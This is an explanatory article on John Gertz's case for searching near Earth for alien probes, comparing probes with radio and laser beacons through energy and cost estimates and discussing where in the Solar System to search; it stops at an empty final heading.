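# John Gertz's case for searching for alien probes near Earth

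## Gertz's argument that aliens would send probes

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the scientific effort to find evidence of technology elsewhere in the universe. For most of its history, it has meant using telescopes to check other stars for radio or laser signals. A few writers, including the California businessman John Gertz, have proposed also looking for alien machines near Earth. In *ET Probes*, Gertz (2016) argued that a civilization wishing to reach Earth would more likely send a robotic spacecraft to the Solar System than beam a signal from its home star. He concluded that astronomers should spend some of their time looking nearby.

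### Signals, the Drake equation and L

Modern SETI began on April 8, 1960, when the astronomer Frank Drake turned a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, towards two nearby Sun-like stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. Neither that search nor any later one has found a signal from another civilization. In 1961 Drake needed an agenda for the first conference on the subject and wrote it as an equation, whose history and terms Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, sets out:

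$$N = R_*\, f_p\, n_e\, f_l\, f_i\, f_c\, L$$

N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that are sending detectable signals now. The first factor is the rate at which Sun-like stars form, and the next five narrow it down, through planets, life and intelligence, to species that try to communicate. The product of these six factors is the number of new broadcasting civilizations per year. L is how long each one keeps broadcasting.

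L is the average time a civilization keeps signaling. Multiplying it by the number of signaling civilizations that arise each year gives the number signaling at any time. The population of a stable town can be worked out the same way, from births per year and average lifespan. Drake guessed that the first six factors multiply to about one per year, which leaves N = L. An L of 100 years would then mean about 100 civilizations signaling at any time among 200 to 400 billion stars, and an L of ten million years would mean about ten million. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Early SETI writers worked under the threat of nuclear war, and some thought that as many as 99% of civilizations would destroy themselves before making contact with Earth. Many authors also use L loosely for the whole life of a civilization, but a civilization might signal for a few thousand years, then give up and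 live on in silence.

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after a question that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015). The paradox arises, according to Haqq-Misra and Baum's *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), because common assumptions about how civilizations form and expand make it improbable that people would have seen no evidence of one by now.

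### Bracewell's messengers

Seven weeks after Drake's first observation began the search for signals, the Stanford University radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell published a paper in *Nature* that proposed looking nearby instead. His interest in interstellar probes continued throughout his later work, according to Centauri Dreams' *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (2026).

Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, argued that unless advanced civilizations are extremely common, the nearest one is probably more than 100 light years away, and about a thousand stars that might support life lie within that distance of it. The civilization would not know which of these stars had anyone listening, so to reach them all by radio it would have to run a thousand transmitters, each well above a megawatt, for many years. Signals sent to Earth would have been wasted for most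 of its history. Bracewell thought it more likely that such a civilization would send a modest probe to each star. Each probe would settle into a circular orbit at a temperate distance, draw its power from the star and wait.

Bracewell also described how a probe might make contact. It would listen for radio from the planet and repeat what it heard, so that people on the ground would pick up apparent echoes of their own broadcasts, delayed by seconds or minutes. If they sent the signal back again, this would show that they had heard the probe, and it would begin its message. He wrote that such a probe "may be here now."

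The same paper contains an early version of the problem of L. Bracewell assumed that there are ten billion suitable stars and that each takes five billion years on average to produce a civilization. If civilizations last five million years, one suitable star in a thousand has one at any given time, and the nearest is about 100 light years away. If they last 500 years, only one in ten million has one, and the nearest is 2,000 light years away. Bracewell concluded that civilizations this short-lived would on average die out too soon for any traffic between stars, by probe or otherwise.

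Robert Freitas took up the idea twenty years later and saw a way around that limit. Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, compared the energy needed to carry information by radio and by spacecraft, and found the difference too small to matter to a very advanced civilization. The choice would then depend on other considerations, which he thought favored probes. A probe near another civilization can converse with it without waiting centuries for each reply. Its makers need not put more resources into it after launch, and it need not disclose where they live. It can also serve as a "safety deposit box" for their culture if they perish. Freitas (1983), in *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, put the last point more generally, arguing that two civilizations can communicate without existing at the same time. He asked for roughly equal spending on searches for radio signals and for probes.

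### The premises of the 2016 paper

Gertz is an amateur astronomer who runs Zorro Productions, which holds the rights to the film and television character Zorro. He joined the board of the SETI Institute, a research organization in California, and became its chairman, which let him see how the field works in practice. *Reinventing SETI*, a review of his later book in The Space Review, calls him both an outsider and an insider.

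In his 2016 paper, Gertz credits Bracewell and Freitas, and several of his reasons are theirs. The paper contains almost no calculation. Gertz also says that nobody had made a serious search for probes, which is a little unfair to Freitas. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) records that Freitas and a colleague, Valdes, looked for probes with optical telescopes in the early 1980s and found nothing.

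Gertz's first premise is that sending probes would take fewer resources than sending a beacon (a signal meant to attract attention). He argues that a factory could make many small probes with the labor and raw materials needed for one gigantic transmitter, and that launching them from an asteroid or small moon, where gravity is weak, would take little energy. He makes the argument on the condition that aliens value time, labor, materials and energy roughly as people do. He concedes that an exact comparison isn't yet possible, because the probe's mass and speed and the beacon's strength and duration are unknown, but he is confident that any reasonable estimate would favor probes by a wide margin. Freitas had thought the two would take about the same energy.

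Much of Gertz's confidence that aliens would send probes comes from how long a beacon would have to run. Senders who have noticed life on Earth cannot know when, or whether, it will produce anyone with a radio telescope. A probe is "one and done," whereas the senders would have to run and fund a beacon the whole time, perhaps for billions of years.

A radio signal is also missed unless the receiver is pointed at its source when it arrives. SETI observers work through long lists of stars, spending a few minutes on each, and alien senders might do the same. In his paper on the Drake equation, Gertz imagines a transmitter and a receiver that each spend ten minutes every five years on the other. Five years contain about 2.6 million minutes, so if the slots fall at random, they have roughly 1 chance in 130,000 of overlapping at all in any one round, and the average wait for a first overlap is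 about 650,000 years. Senders could avoid this by keeping a transmitter trained on Earth permanently, but they would then need one for every star on their list, whereas a probe in the Solar System would need to signal only Earth.

Gertz treats the slowness of probes as an advantage. The first thing a distant observer would notice about Earth is an atmosphere altered by life, which appeared hundreds of millions of years or more before radio, so senders responding to it would be in no hurry. A slow probe would need far less energy, because the energy of motion grows with the square of speed. At 30 kilometers per second, a probe would take about a million years to cover 100 light years, compared with a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light, the speed Freitas used in many of his calculations. The slower probe would carry a millionth of the energy per kilogram. It would also be easier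 to stop at its destination and would suffer less from collisions with dust.

Once here, the probe could stay quiet until it detected radio leaking from Earth, then signal us using very little power, which Gertz guesses would be less than 10 watts. A 10-watt transmitter as far away as the Sun would reach Earth as strongly as a transmitter of about 400 trillion watts 100 light years away, if both radiated equally in all directions. Gertz also thinks present radio telescopes might notice an interstellar beacon of ordinary strength but probably could not read any message in it.

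Gertz's last practical reason is safety. A signal sent from a home star reveals that star's position to anyone who receives it, including hostile listeners along the way. A probe can hide where it came from. Gertz supposes that an intelligent probe might first study the beings it finds and reveal its origin only if it judged them harmless.

### Outliving the sender

The most important premise concerns L, the length of time a civilization broadcasts. If a civilization loses interest or dies out, and its last signals pass Earth before people build telescopes, nobody here will ever detect them. A probe can remain near Earth and be found after the civilization that sent it has gone.

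Gertz does not quantify the advantage of probes over broadcasts in 2016, but a rough calculation can illustrate it. Gertz (2021), in *The Search for Deliberate Interstellar SETI Signals May Be Futile*, suggests that aliens who knew the age of Earth, but could predict the arrival of a technological species only to within a billion years or so, might have had to start transmitting a billion years ago. If a civilization broadcasts for 10,000 years, starting at a random time in that billion, the chance that it is broadcasting now is 10,000 divided by 1,000,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. If it instead sends a probe that arrives at a random time and works for 100 million years, the chance that the probe is working now is 1 in 10. With ten such civilizations acting independently, the chance that at least one is broadcasting now is only about 1 in 10,000, while the chance of at least one working probe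 is about 65%.

The second figure assumes a machine that runs for 100 million years, and nobody knows how to build one. Centauri Dreams' *Immortal Interstellar Probes* treats electronics and power systems that stay reliable for centuries between the stars as technology still to be developed. Tomaswick (2026), in *Are Alien Probes Hiding in Our Backyard*, cites the five human spacecraft on their way out of the Solar System as proof that spacefaring civilizations build interstellar probes, but none of the five will still be operating if it ever enters another system.

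The probe's advantage is the ratio of its working life to the broadcast's. A probe that failed after 10,000 years would do no better than the broadcast, and a civilization that broadcast for 100 million years would do as well as the probe. So Gertz overstates the case when he writes in 2021 that probes remove the need for L altogether. Probes replace the lifetime of a civilization, which nobody can estimate, with the lifetime of a machine, which is also unknown but is partly a question of engineering.

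### Why there might be many

Gertz gives three reasons why probes, if they exist, could be plentiful. Many civilizations may have sent them, the probes would accumulate here even as their makers died out, and a single civilization might send new versions as its culture changed. He suggests that if humans had sent a probe 200 years ago with Newton, Rembrandt and Beethoven on board, they would by now want to send another with Einstein, Tarantino and Elvis.

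The third possibility is self-replication, in which a probe builds copies of itself from local raw materials. This could far outweigh the other two. Freitas had calculated that if each probe built ten more, eleven generations would be enough to explore the Galaxy, in one to ten million years. The eleventh generation would contain 100 billion probes from one launch, approaching the number of stars in the Milky Way. Gertz has in mind a more local version, in which a probe duplicates itself after reaching the Solar System.

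Gertz thinks it unlikely that the Solar System is full of probes continuously transmitting to Earth, since somebody would probably have picked up a signal by accident. If there are many probes, most must be silent or transmit rarely.

### What the senders would get out of it

Gertz spends almost a page on the objection that a civilization would have little reason to send a probe to a planet with only simple life, when signals would let it trade information with other civilizations. Two civilizations 500 light years apart would wait 1,000 years for each answer, but they could begin with samples, build trust and exchange everything they know in less than 10,000 years. A civilization that sends a probe to a planet with only simple life may wait hundreds of millions of years for a first response.

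Gertz argues that a civilization might send probes without expecting anything in return. Missionaries have endured great discomfort to spread a religion in distant places, and Drake and the astronomer Carl Sagan took trouble over messages for spacecraft that were heading nowhere in particular. One alien "billionaire" acting once would be enough to send a probe, whereas a beacon needs the support of every later generation. A society facing its own end might also send one so that something of itself survives. Gertz also suggests that a probe could keep its library behind a password and give humans access only if they use the genome it carries to bring its makers back to life.

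These motives are guesses, as Gertz more or less admits. The lone billionaire is the most useful of them, because it requires only a single decision rather than a lasting policy. But Gertz does not mention that one eccentric sending one probe to one star would not fill the Galaxy with probes unless the probe could copy itself.

Gertz also suggests that a probe might be a form of life in its own right. SETI scientists commonly say that aliens are more likely to broadcast than to visit, because a journey between stars would take a biological crew many generations. They also often say that the first alien intelligence people meet may be artificial. Gertz combines these ideas. A biological species could invent artificial intelligence and copy its own minds into it, and the resulting beings, which might go on to reproduce and redesign themselves, could survive a voyage that would kill their biological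 ancestors. Such a probe might be able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person, and its arrival would count as a visit by aliens.

### From a modest request to a warning

Gertz ends his 2016 paper, *ET Probes: Looking Here as Well as There*, by asking only that "some search time be allotted to asteroids," which he considers the best place to look. He points out that a telescope aimed at an asteroid is also pointed at the stars behind it.

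Over the next five years, Gertz proposed a way for the probes to report back. In *Nodes*, Gertz (2017) proposed relay stations spread through the Galaxy, which would pool the knowledge of many civilizations and enlist new ones. In *‘Oumuamua and Scout ET Probes*, Gertz (2019) argued that probes would benefit from such a network to send their findings home. *Maybe the Aliens Really Are Here*, his 2021 opinion piece in Scientific American, described a full scheme in which simple craft would fly past young planetary systems every 200 million years or so, and more capable ones would stay permanently near planets whose air shows signs of complex life. If one of these detected early television in 1950 and sent a request for instructions to a base 150 light years away, the reply would arrive in 2250 at the earliest.

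The probe in the 2016 paper mainly carried a message for whoever might find it, and Gertz had trouble explaining why anyone would send one. The later probe gathers information for its owners, so the motive is much easier to see. But the argument now also assumes a working network across the Galaxy, and there is no evidence for that either.

At the same time, Gertz took a firmer position against signals. His 2021 paper, whose title calls the search for deliberate interstellar signals possibly futile, lists so many obstacles to signaling that he thinks probes may be the "only viable option" for opening two-way communication. He allows three exceptions. About 750 stars lie within 35 light years, close enough for anyone there to have received early television and answered it. A civilization commanding the energy of a whole galaxy might signal to other galaxies. And telescopes might still detect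 technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology, such as city lights or waste heat, that need not be intended as messages.

In 2016 Gertz mentioned, as other people's ideas, that silent probes might be spying on Earth or might have orders to destroy it. In 2021 he made the threat part of his own case. He wrote that defense might be a main reason for stationing probes near planets with life, and that machines able to destroy humanity might already be judging it.

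In his book *Reinventing SETI*, Gertz (2025) gives that possibility much more prominence. He writes that artificially intelligent probes may be watching now and forming a poor opinion of humanity from the evening news. He adds a demand for contingency plans for the discovery of a probe in the Solar System, drawn up by several countries with experts from many fields. In one chapter title he calls humankind "utterly unprepared" for contact, and in another he proposes a treaty.

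No discovery prompted this change of tone. Gertz's book prints a blank space as its summary of the hard evidence on whether aliens would be kind or hostile, and he advises people who enjoy speculating to run the search anyway. The Space Review compared his talk of disguised asteroids to B-grade science fiction. It also found it odd that a book so critical of radio searches should praise Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded program that runs such searches with newer equipment.

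## Are probes better than signals?

Gertz was confident in 2016 that probes would cost far less than beacons, but he didn't calculate either cost. Other researchers have worked out parts of the comparison. The answer depends heavily on whether the sender wants to announce itself or deliver a large amount of information.

### The case for signals

Nothing travels faster than a radio or laser signal. It crosses 100 light years in a century, while a spacecraft moving at a thousandth of the speed of light needs 100,000 years. The signal has no parts that can fail on the way, and its transmitter stays at home, where somebody can repair it. One transmitter can also send signals to many stars.

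The physicists James and Gregory Benford, who are brothers, and Dominic Benford of NASA estimated what it would cost to build a beacon with present technology. The strength of a beam depends on the transmitter's power multiplied by the antenna's area, so a builder can trade one for the other. Benford, Benford and Benford (2008), in *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons*, write the construction cost as

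$$C = aA + pP$$

where A is the area, P is the power, and a and p are the prices of a square meter and a watt. For any given beam strength, C is lowest when the builder spends equal amounts on the two. To reach twice as far, the beam must be four times as strong, which takes twice the area and twice the power, so the cost only doubles. At long range, where the Galaxy is effectively a flat disk, doubling the range brings in about four times as many stars, and the cost per star halves.

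Their main example is a $4.1 billion beacon that transmits at 1 gigahertz, with a power of 0.69 gigawatts and an antenna 1.6 kilometers across. They estimate that a similar beacon at 10 gigahertz would be almost seven times cheaper. Benford and Benford (2010) later estimated in *SETI Realities* that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $200 million to $2 billion.

These savings make the beacon harder to detect. It would sweep its narrow beam along the plane of the Galaxy. If each sweep took a year, each star would receive the beam for about 1.2 seconds a year. A telescope pointed in the right direction for ten minutes at a random time would have about 1 chance in 50,000 of catching it. Benford, Benford and Benford (2008), in *Searching for Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons*, therefore recommend watching the galactic plane for years at a time. They think of such beacons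 as announcements or memorials, perhaps with directions to a weaker signal that carries more information.

Gertz cites both papers to support his view that probes are cheaper, although the papers are about what beacons would cost and how to find them. They do support his view on one point, the cost of running a beacon, which the Benfords put at about 10% of the construction cost. If that is an annual rate, running the $4.1 billion beacon for a million years would cost about $400 trillion.

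But a sender might not need to transmit for a million years. *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (2026) also divides a project's cost into a one-time part and a part that grows with its duration, and it still favors beacons made of many cheap, sturdy lasers. Serious projects would last centuries or millennia, according to the paper. Gertz is considering senders who start when they detect life and then wait for technology to appear. A sender who already knew that someone had telescopes could stop much sooner.

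Another advantage of searching for signals is that a telescope can pick up radiation that nobody meant as a message, such as radar that scans for dangerous asteroids or beams that push spacecraft. The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan treated such leakage as no less likely than a deliberate signal to be detected first. We would therefore still have a reason to observe other stars even if every civilization in the Galaxy sent its messages by probe.

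### Energy per bit

The best quantitative argument for probes appeared twelve years before Gertz's paper. In 2004 Christopher Rose, an electrical engineer at Rutgers University, and the physicist Gregory Wright published a letter in *Nature* on "inscribed matter", their term for a message written into a physical object. They compared the energy needed to deliver such an object with the energy needed to radiate the same message. A radio beam spreads out as it travels, so almost all its energy misses the receiver, while the object arrives whole.

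In *Cosmic Communications*, Rose compares sending inscribed matter with sending radio signals between two dishes like the 305-meter one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. He and Wright found inscribed matter about 5 × 10¹⁵ times more efficient before counting shielding and other extra requirements, and about 100 million times more efficient afterwards. By Rose's comparison, if sending the object took as much energy as lifting a bag of sugar one meter, radio would take as much as lifting a cruise liner the same distance.

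Radio uses less energy when the message is short. A transmitter uses energy for every bit, but a spacecraft takes almost the same energy to launch however much information it carries. Sullivan (2004), in *Message in a bottle*, a commentary published with the letter, gives the example of all the written and electronic information then on Earth, about 10¹⁹ bits. In principle it would fit into one gram of material, but that gram would need 10,000 kilograms of equipment to accelerate it to a thousandth of the speed of light, protect it for 10,000 light years and stop it at the other end, and a one-line greeting would need nearly as much.

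Rose puts the break-even point at about 10¹⁴ bits (12.5 terabytes) over 10,000 light years. Peplow's *ET write home* (2004) gives the same figure for 1,000 light years. Radio should do better at the shorter distance, so the threshold is rough at best.

Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute told Peplow that she was "sticking with radio." She agreed that people should look for artifacts nearby, but thought the first contact mattered most and didn't require a long message. *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations (2021)* similarly argues that the known advantage of inscribed matter applies only to messages that carry a lot of information. An object meant to attract attention must also stand out from the rocks around it, which takes extra energy.

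Seth Shostak, also of the SETI Institute, defends signals on grounds of speed in *Does ET Use Snail Mail?*. He accepts that sending information physically can be efficient, but points out that a larger antenna array would cut the energy radio needs by a factor of about a million at 100 light years. A laser could send the text of every book in the Library of Congress in less than a day, and it would arrive in a little over a century. The laser would need ten trillion watts, more than half of the 17 trillion that the Benfords give for the world's total power production. Running it for a day would use enough energy to launch about 19,000 one-ton probes at a thousandth of the speed of light.

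More recent work supports Rose and Wright on long messages. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) calculates that inscribed matter can deliver about 10¹¹ bits per joule. An X-ray beam would need kilometer-wide optics at both ends to match this over the distance to the nearest stars. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) compares data rates instead of energy and also favors inscribed matter for long distances, unless the object is slow or carries little information.

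None of this settles which method aliens would choose. *Inscribed Matter Communication* (2016) concludes that artifacts are more likely evidence than signals, provided that energy is a fair measure of engineering difficulty. Sullivan doubted that anyone could know whether that is true of an alien economy. A transmitter may waste energy and still be much easier to build than a probe that can navigate to another star.

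### One target or a million

A rough illustration shows how much depends on the number of targets. Launching a 1,000-kilogram probe at 300 kilometers per second, a thousandth of the speed of light, takes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000 \times (300{,}000)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

In 1.4 years, a one-megawatt beacon uses as much energy as the probe. If the beacon has to run for a million years to reach one planet, it uses about 700,000 times as much.

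With a million target stars, the probes' energy advantage disappears. Launching a million probes would take 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, while a single beacon shared among all the stars would use 3.2 × 10¹⁹ joules in a million years. Each star would receive the beacon for a millionth of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. The example leaves out braking and engine losses, which would increase the energy the probes need. But one megawatt is very little for a beacon, and the Benfords' example uses 690 times as much.

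Sharing a beacon among many stars makes its signal harder to detect at each one, but less than proportionally, because the ease of detection grows with the square root of the time the signal is on. The Benfords calculate that a transmitter giving each of 600 stars one second every ten minutes would cost a six-hundredth as much per star as one pointed constantly at a single star, while its signal would be only about 25 times harder to detect.

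Rose answers that sharing one signal among many stars helps radio very little when the message is long, because a tight beam reaches few stars at once and a wide one wastes far more energy. He compares broadcasting in all directions with sending a shielded package to every star in a galaxy. By his calculation, the galaxy would have to be about ten times larger than the visible universe before broadcasting used less energy.

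### Gertz's other objections to signals

In his 2021 paper, Gertz raises several difficulties with signals that have little to do with the cost of transmission, including the need to listen for replies. A civilization 100 light years away that signals Earth must have a receiver ready 200 years later, and it cannot know how long people will take to decode the message and agree on an answer. If it signals a million stars, it may need a million receivers. This is a good argument against trying to start conversations by radio, but it doesn't apply to the Benfords' announcements, which are sent without expecting a reply.

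A reply might also be badly out of date. Gertz imagines that people had sent a message 3,000 years ago to a planet 1,500 light years away. They might have included the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and arithmetic without a zero, and an answer suited to that level of knowledge would be arriving about now. However, a probe that has been traveling for a million years also carries old information. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) suggests a partial remedy, giving the probe a library large enough to keep its finders busy while they wait for a first interstellar reply.

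Gertz's technical objections are weaker. He writes that dust would dim lasers to invisibility within 1,000 light years in most directions. According to Benford and colleagues, a laser pulse loses about 40% of its energy over that distance and still has about a sixth left at 3,000 light years. Gertz also argues that gas between the stars would scatter radio waves and garble the message. The Benfords find that this effect fades at higher frequencies and that senders can ignore it at around 10 gigahertz, where beacons are also cheaper. Gertz adds that senders might expect the recipients to build the enormous telescope, in which case present telescopes would be too small to detect the signals, but that could equally be a reason to build larger ones.

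Gertz's best objection to signals is that the recipients might not understand them. People still cannot read the Indus script, which other humans wrote. A message might begin with arithmetic and go on to physics, for example by using 1,836, the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's, to identify the two particles, but nobody has shown how to get from there to ideas such as love or democracy. Gertz thinks aliens could even mistake the plaques on the Pioneer spacecraft, which show two naked humans, for a declaration of war. A probe near Earth could avoid this problem by studying television for decades and then speaking to people in English.

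A probe could do so only if it were a working, intelligent machine. The inscribed object that Rose and Wright found efficient would be as hard to read as a radio message. Gertz's case for probes combines the efficiency of a passive object with the abilities of an active probe, but an active probe would be heavier and much harder to keep working.

Gertz's three exceptions still leave astronomers plenty to look for. Each year, more nearby stars join the list of those whose inhabitants could have answered early television, because the distance from which a reply could have reached us grows by half a light year. He would extend that distance a little, since aliens might have noticed city lights or carbon dioxide from the Industrial Revolution before television. He thinks signaling to another whole galaxy would take fewer resources than sending it a fleet of probes, and would be safer because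 enemies would have so far to travel. The technosignatures he lists also include industrial chemicals in a planet's air, nuclear waste dumped in a star and giant structures that pass in front of a star.

### What would have to keep working

Even a passive package would probably need some working parts. Frank Drake, whom Shostak quotes, considered it extremely hard to launch a craft accurately enough to land on or orbit a planet 100 light years away. The planet's position would shift slightly and unpredictably during a 100,000-year journey, so the craft would have to steer at the end, with sensors, circuits and fuel that had survived the trip. Paul Horowitz, a Harvard physicist who has searched for laser signals, asked in Astronomy magazine how anyone could throw a pellet of inscribed matter across interstellar space and have much chance of it arriving.

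Gertz's probe must keep working long after it arrives. He suggests it might burrow into an asteroid for protection from radiation and come out briefly, perhaps once a century, to listen for radio from Earth. At that rate, it would wake a million times in 100 million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its risk of a fatal fault at each waking would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. The probe would need a clock to wake it, a source of power, a receiver, a computer able to recognize artificial radio, and a transmitter. Gertz also gives it something like a 3D printer for repairs. The printer would wear out too, so the probe would have to be able to rebuild it from materials it could find and refine on the asteroid.

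If aliens can build machines that repair themselves for millions of years, they can also use them to maintain a beacon. The Benfords suggest that a proud civilization might leave a beacon for robots to tend after its extinction. They also note that a large array of antennas degrades gradually, because the rest keep working when a few fail. Long-lived machines would therefore help signals, as well as probes, outlive their senders. A probe would still have one advantage, because it could stay dormant nearly all the time, while a beacon would have to keep using power.

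### Reporting home

By 2019 Gertz had recognized another problem. A probe could send people information about its makers, but it would need a massive transmitter to send its makers information about people. Gertz and Geoff Marcy, an astronomer known for discovering planets around other stars, calculated how severe this problem is in *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022).

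They consider two identical probes, each with optics of diameter D, a distance d apart. If the sender spreads an energy E over a time T, using light of wavelength λ, the receiver collects

$$\text{photons per second} = \frac{\pi^2 E D^4}{4hcT\lambda d^2}$$

where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. Larger optics help twice, by narrowing the outgoing beam and by catching more of it at the other end, so doubling D gives 16 times as many photons. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter as many. Each photon carries about one bit.

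As a benchmark, Gertz and Marcy use a probe with 1-meter optics sending from the Solar System to Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away. A beam of visible light would be about 15 million kilometers wide on arrival, and a 1-meter receiver would catch one photon in 2 × 10²⁰. A hundred kilograms of uranium-235 could power the sending of 5 × 10³³ ultraviolet photons, and the receiver would catch about 2 × 10¹³ of them. Gertz and Marcy give this as roughly 20 terabytes, but at one bit per photon it is only about 2.5 terabytes. They also combine the energy of ultraviolet photons with the beam width of visible light. An ultraviolet beam would be about four times narrower and would deliver some 16 times as much data. Either way, the probe would use its whole supply of fuel to deliver a small amount of data.

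They consider using the Sun's gravity as a lens, from a point at least 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. They judge this too difficult, partly because the planets' gravity moves the Sun and the probe would have to follow that motion for thousands of years. They prefer a chain of relays (Gertz's nodes) 0.01 light years apart. Reaching Alpha Centauri would take about 420 relays. Each would have a transmitter, a small telescope for tracking its neighbors, a computer, an engine and an energy supply. If one failed, its neighbors could skip it, but the data rate across the gap would fall to a quarter until the others moved closer together.

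Gertz and Marcy suggest that a mass-produced relay might cost no more than a luxury car, but a chain of relays still loses the advantage of a cheap single launch. In their example, each relay works for a million years on the energy from completely converting 10 kilograms of matter, which averages about 29 kilowatts. The 420 relays together would use 12 megawatts, twelve times the power of the beacon in the illustration above. The chain would carry far more information than such a beacon, but it would reach only the nearest star system. A chain 100 light years long would need 10,000 relays, and if each lasted a million years on average, one would fail every century.

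Fewer, larger probes might serve the same purpose. By Gertz and Marcy's formula, two probes with optics about 20 meters across could exchange data directly over 4.2 light years as fast as two relays with 1-meter optics could over 0.01 light years, using the same energy per probe. Gertz and Marcy accept that larger optics would reduce the number of relays, and they think a probe the size of a medium asteroid might need none between neighboring stars. But a probe that large would be very different from the small, cheap one Gertz described in 2016, which he guessed would be between a basketball and a car in size.

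The network also needs maintenance, and in 2019 Gertz doubted that any single civilization could provide it. He proposed a club of civilizations instead. Gertz and Marcy add that a probe might ask humans to build replacement relays in return for information. These arrangements might work, but they bring back the long commitment that probes were supposed to avoid. They would require a million years of repairs, which the billionaire who pays for a single probe could not fund.

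Reporting home would also make it harder for the senders to hide. Whoever found one relay could look for the next and follow a simple chain back to the civilization that built it. A large network could hide its members better, since messages might take many routes and the first relay wouldn't have to be in the direction of home. A lone probe that never reports back would reveal the least, but its makers would never learn what it found.

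## Where to look nearby, and what searches have found

In 2016 Gertz judged each part of the Solar System by how long a small machine could survive there and how easily people could find it.

### Asteroids or Earth's companions

Gertz ranks the asteroids of the inner Solar System first among places to look. Their gravity is weak, so a probe can land on one with little fuel, and they have no air, lava or shifting crust to destroy it. They also contain raw materials for repairs and lie close enough to the Sun for solar power. Most orbit near the plane of the planets, which reduces the area astronomers would have to search.

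Gertz thinks Earth is a poor place to look because lava, glaciers or sediment would have buried an ancient probe. A probe could shelter from radiation by burying itself in the Moon, but it would find fewer useful materials there and need more fuel to land. Some of the other large moons have volcanoes or moving ice. In the outer Solar System, sunlight is weak, a beacon would need much more power to reach Earth, and there are trillions of comets to check.

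Gertz also rejects the Lagrange points, five places where a small object can keep pace with two larger ones, such as Earth and the Moon. He argues that a probe there would face constant radiation and need an engine that worked for eons to hold its position. *The Search for Technosignatures* explains that two of the five points are stable, so his claim about the engine is too broad.

To find a probe on an asteroid, Gertz would listen for its beacon of under 10 watts, which might simply go "beep! beep! beep!" People would then have to fetch the probe, which he guesses is smaller than a car, to get the rest of its information. He suggests starting with asteroids that astronomers have already studied by radar, in case the radar activated a probe.

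Five years later, in *Strategies for the Detection of ET Probes Within Our Own Solar System*, Gertz (2021) widened the search. He added Earth orbit, where the United States, Russia and China might each mistake an alien satellite for a rival's. He also became more favorable to searching the Moon, which may suit a probe less well than an asteroid does but has a surface that is far easier to examine.

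The physicist James Benford, one of the brothers who estimated the cost of beacons, prefers to search co-orbital objects, which circle the Sun in about a year and so stay in Earth's region of space. As Gertz summarizes his case, a probe there would have a closer view of Earth and stronger sunlight than in the main asteroid belt, along with metals and other materials for repairs. Some of these orbits may stay stable for millions of years. Gertz counted 17 such objects in 2021, including 2010 TK7, which is about 300 meters wide and orbits the Sun ahead of Earth.

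Benford's choice of co-orbital objects seems better than the main belt for a probe meant to watch Earth. The seventeen objects are also few enough for astronomers to examine every one. However, some co-orbital objects spend long periods far from Earth. An object on a horseshoe orbit drifts towards Earth until Earth's gravity turns it back, and it may then take decades or centuries to approach Earth from the other side. In May 2025, China launched the Tianwen-2 spacecraft to photograph and sample one of Benford's targets, Kamo'oalewa (2016 HO3). At close range, a camera can show surface details far too small for any telescope on Earth to see.

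### How a local search differs

When astronomers pick up an unexplained signal, they usually return to the same coordinates, but a transmitter in the Solar System, such as one on an asteroid, would have moved against the background stars. Gertz advises working out which asteroids were in view at the time and pointing the telescope at their new positions. He recommends observing each asteroid for at least one full rotation, because the transmitter may be on the far side.

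Gertz would apply this to the "Wow!" signal, a strong radio signal that an Ohio telescope recorded for 72 seconds in 1977 and that nobody has found again. Any fixed source took about 72 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so the signal's length is not evidence of a rotating asteroid. But he is right that looking again at the same spot in the sky would not have tested for a source in the Solar System.

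A nearby transmitter should also be much brighter than one at another star, so searchers can trade sensitivity for a wider view. Gertz calculates that the Arecibo telescope, spending ten minutes on each patch, would have needed about 380 years to cover the whole sky, even if it could point everywhere. The Allen Telescope Array, a group of 42 small dishes in California, would need about two years to cover the three-quarters of the sky it can see.

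Gertz notes that ten of those dishes can detect Voyager's 23-watt transmitter at 106 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. But Voyager concentrates its signal with a large dish aimed at Earth, and a probe with a simple antenna would be much harder to detect.

A silent probe is even harder to find. ATLAS, a survey that looks for asteroids on course to hit Earth, can detect an object 10 meters wide only within about 0.04 AU, or 6 million kilometers. For equally reflective and equally well-lit objects, the detection distance is roughly proportional to width, so ATLAS could detect a 4-meter probe out to about 2.4 million kilometers and one the size of a basketball out to less than half the distance to the Moon. It would therefore miss the probe Gertz describes almost anywhere he expects it to be.

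A working probe would also give off heat, but Gertz estimates that it would take hundreds of megawatts to make an asteroid look suspicious. A dark asteroid 300 meters wide, at Earth's distance from the Sun, already radiates roughly 90 megawatts of absorbed sunlight as heat. Astronomers rarely know an asteroid's exact size, so they couldn't distinguish a few extra kilowatts from an error in their size estimate. An object 10 meters wide receives only about 0.1 megawatts of sunlight, so much less extra heat would look suspicious, if a telescope could measure the object's heat at all.

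### Listening to interstellar visitors

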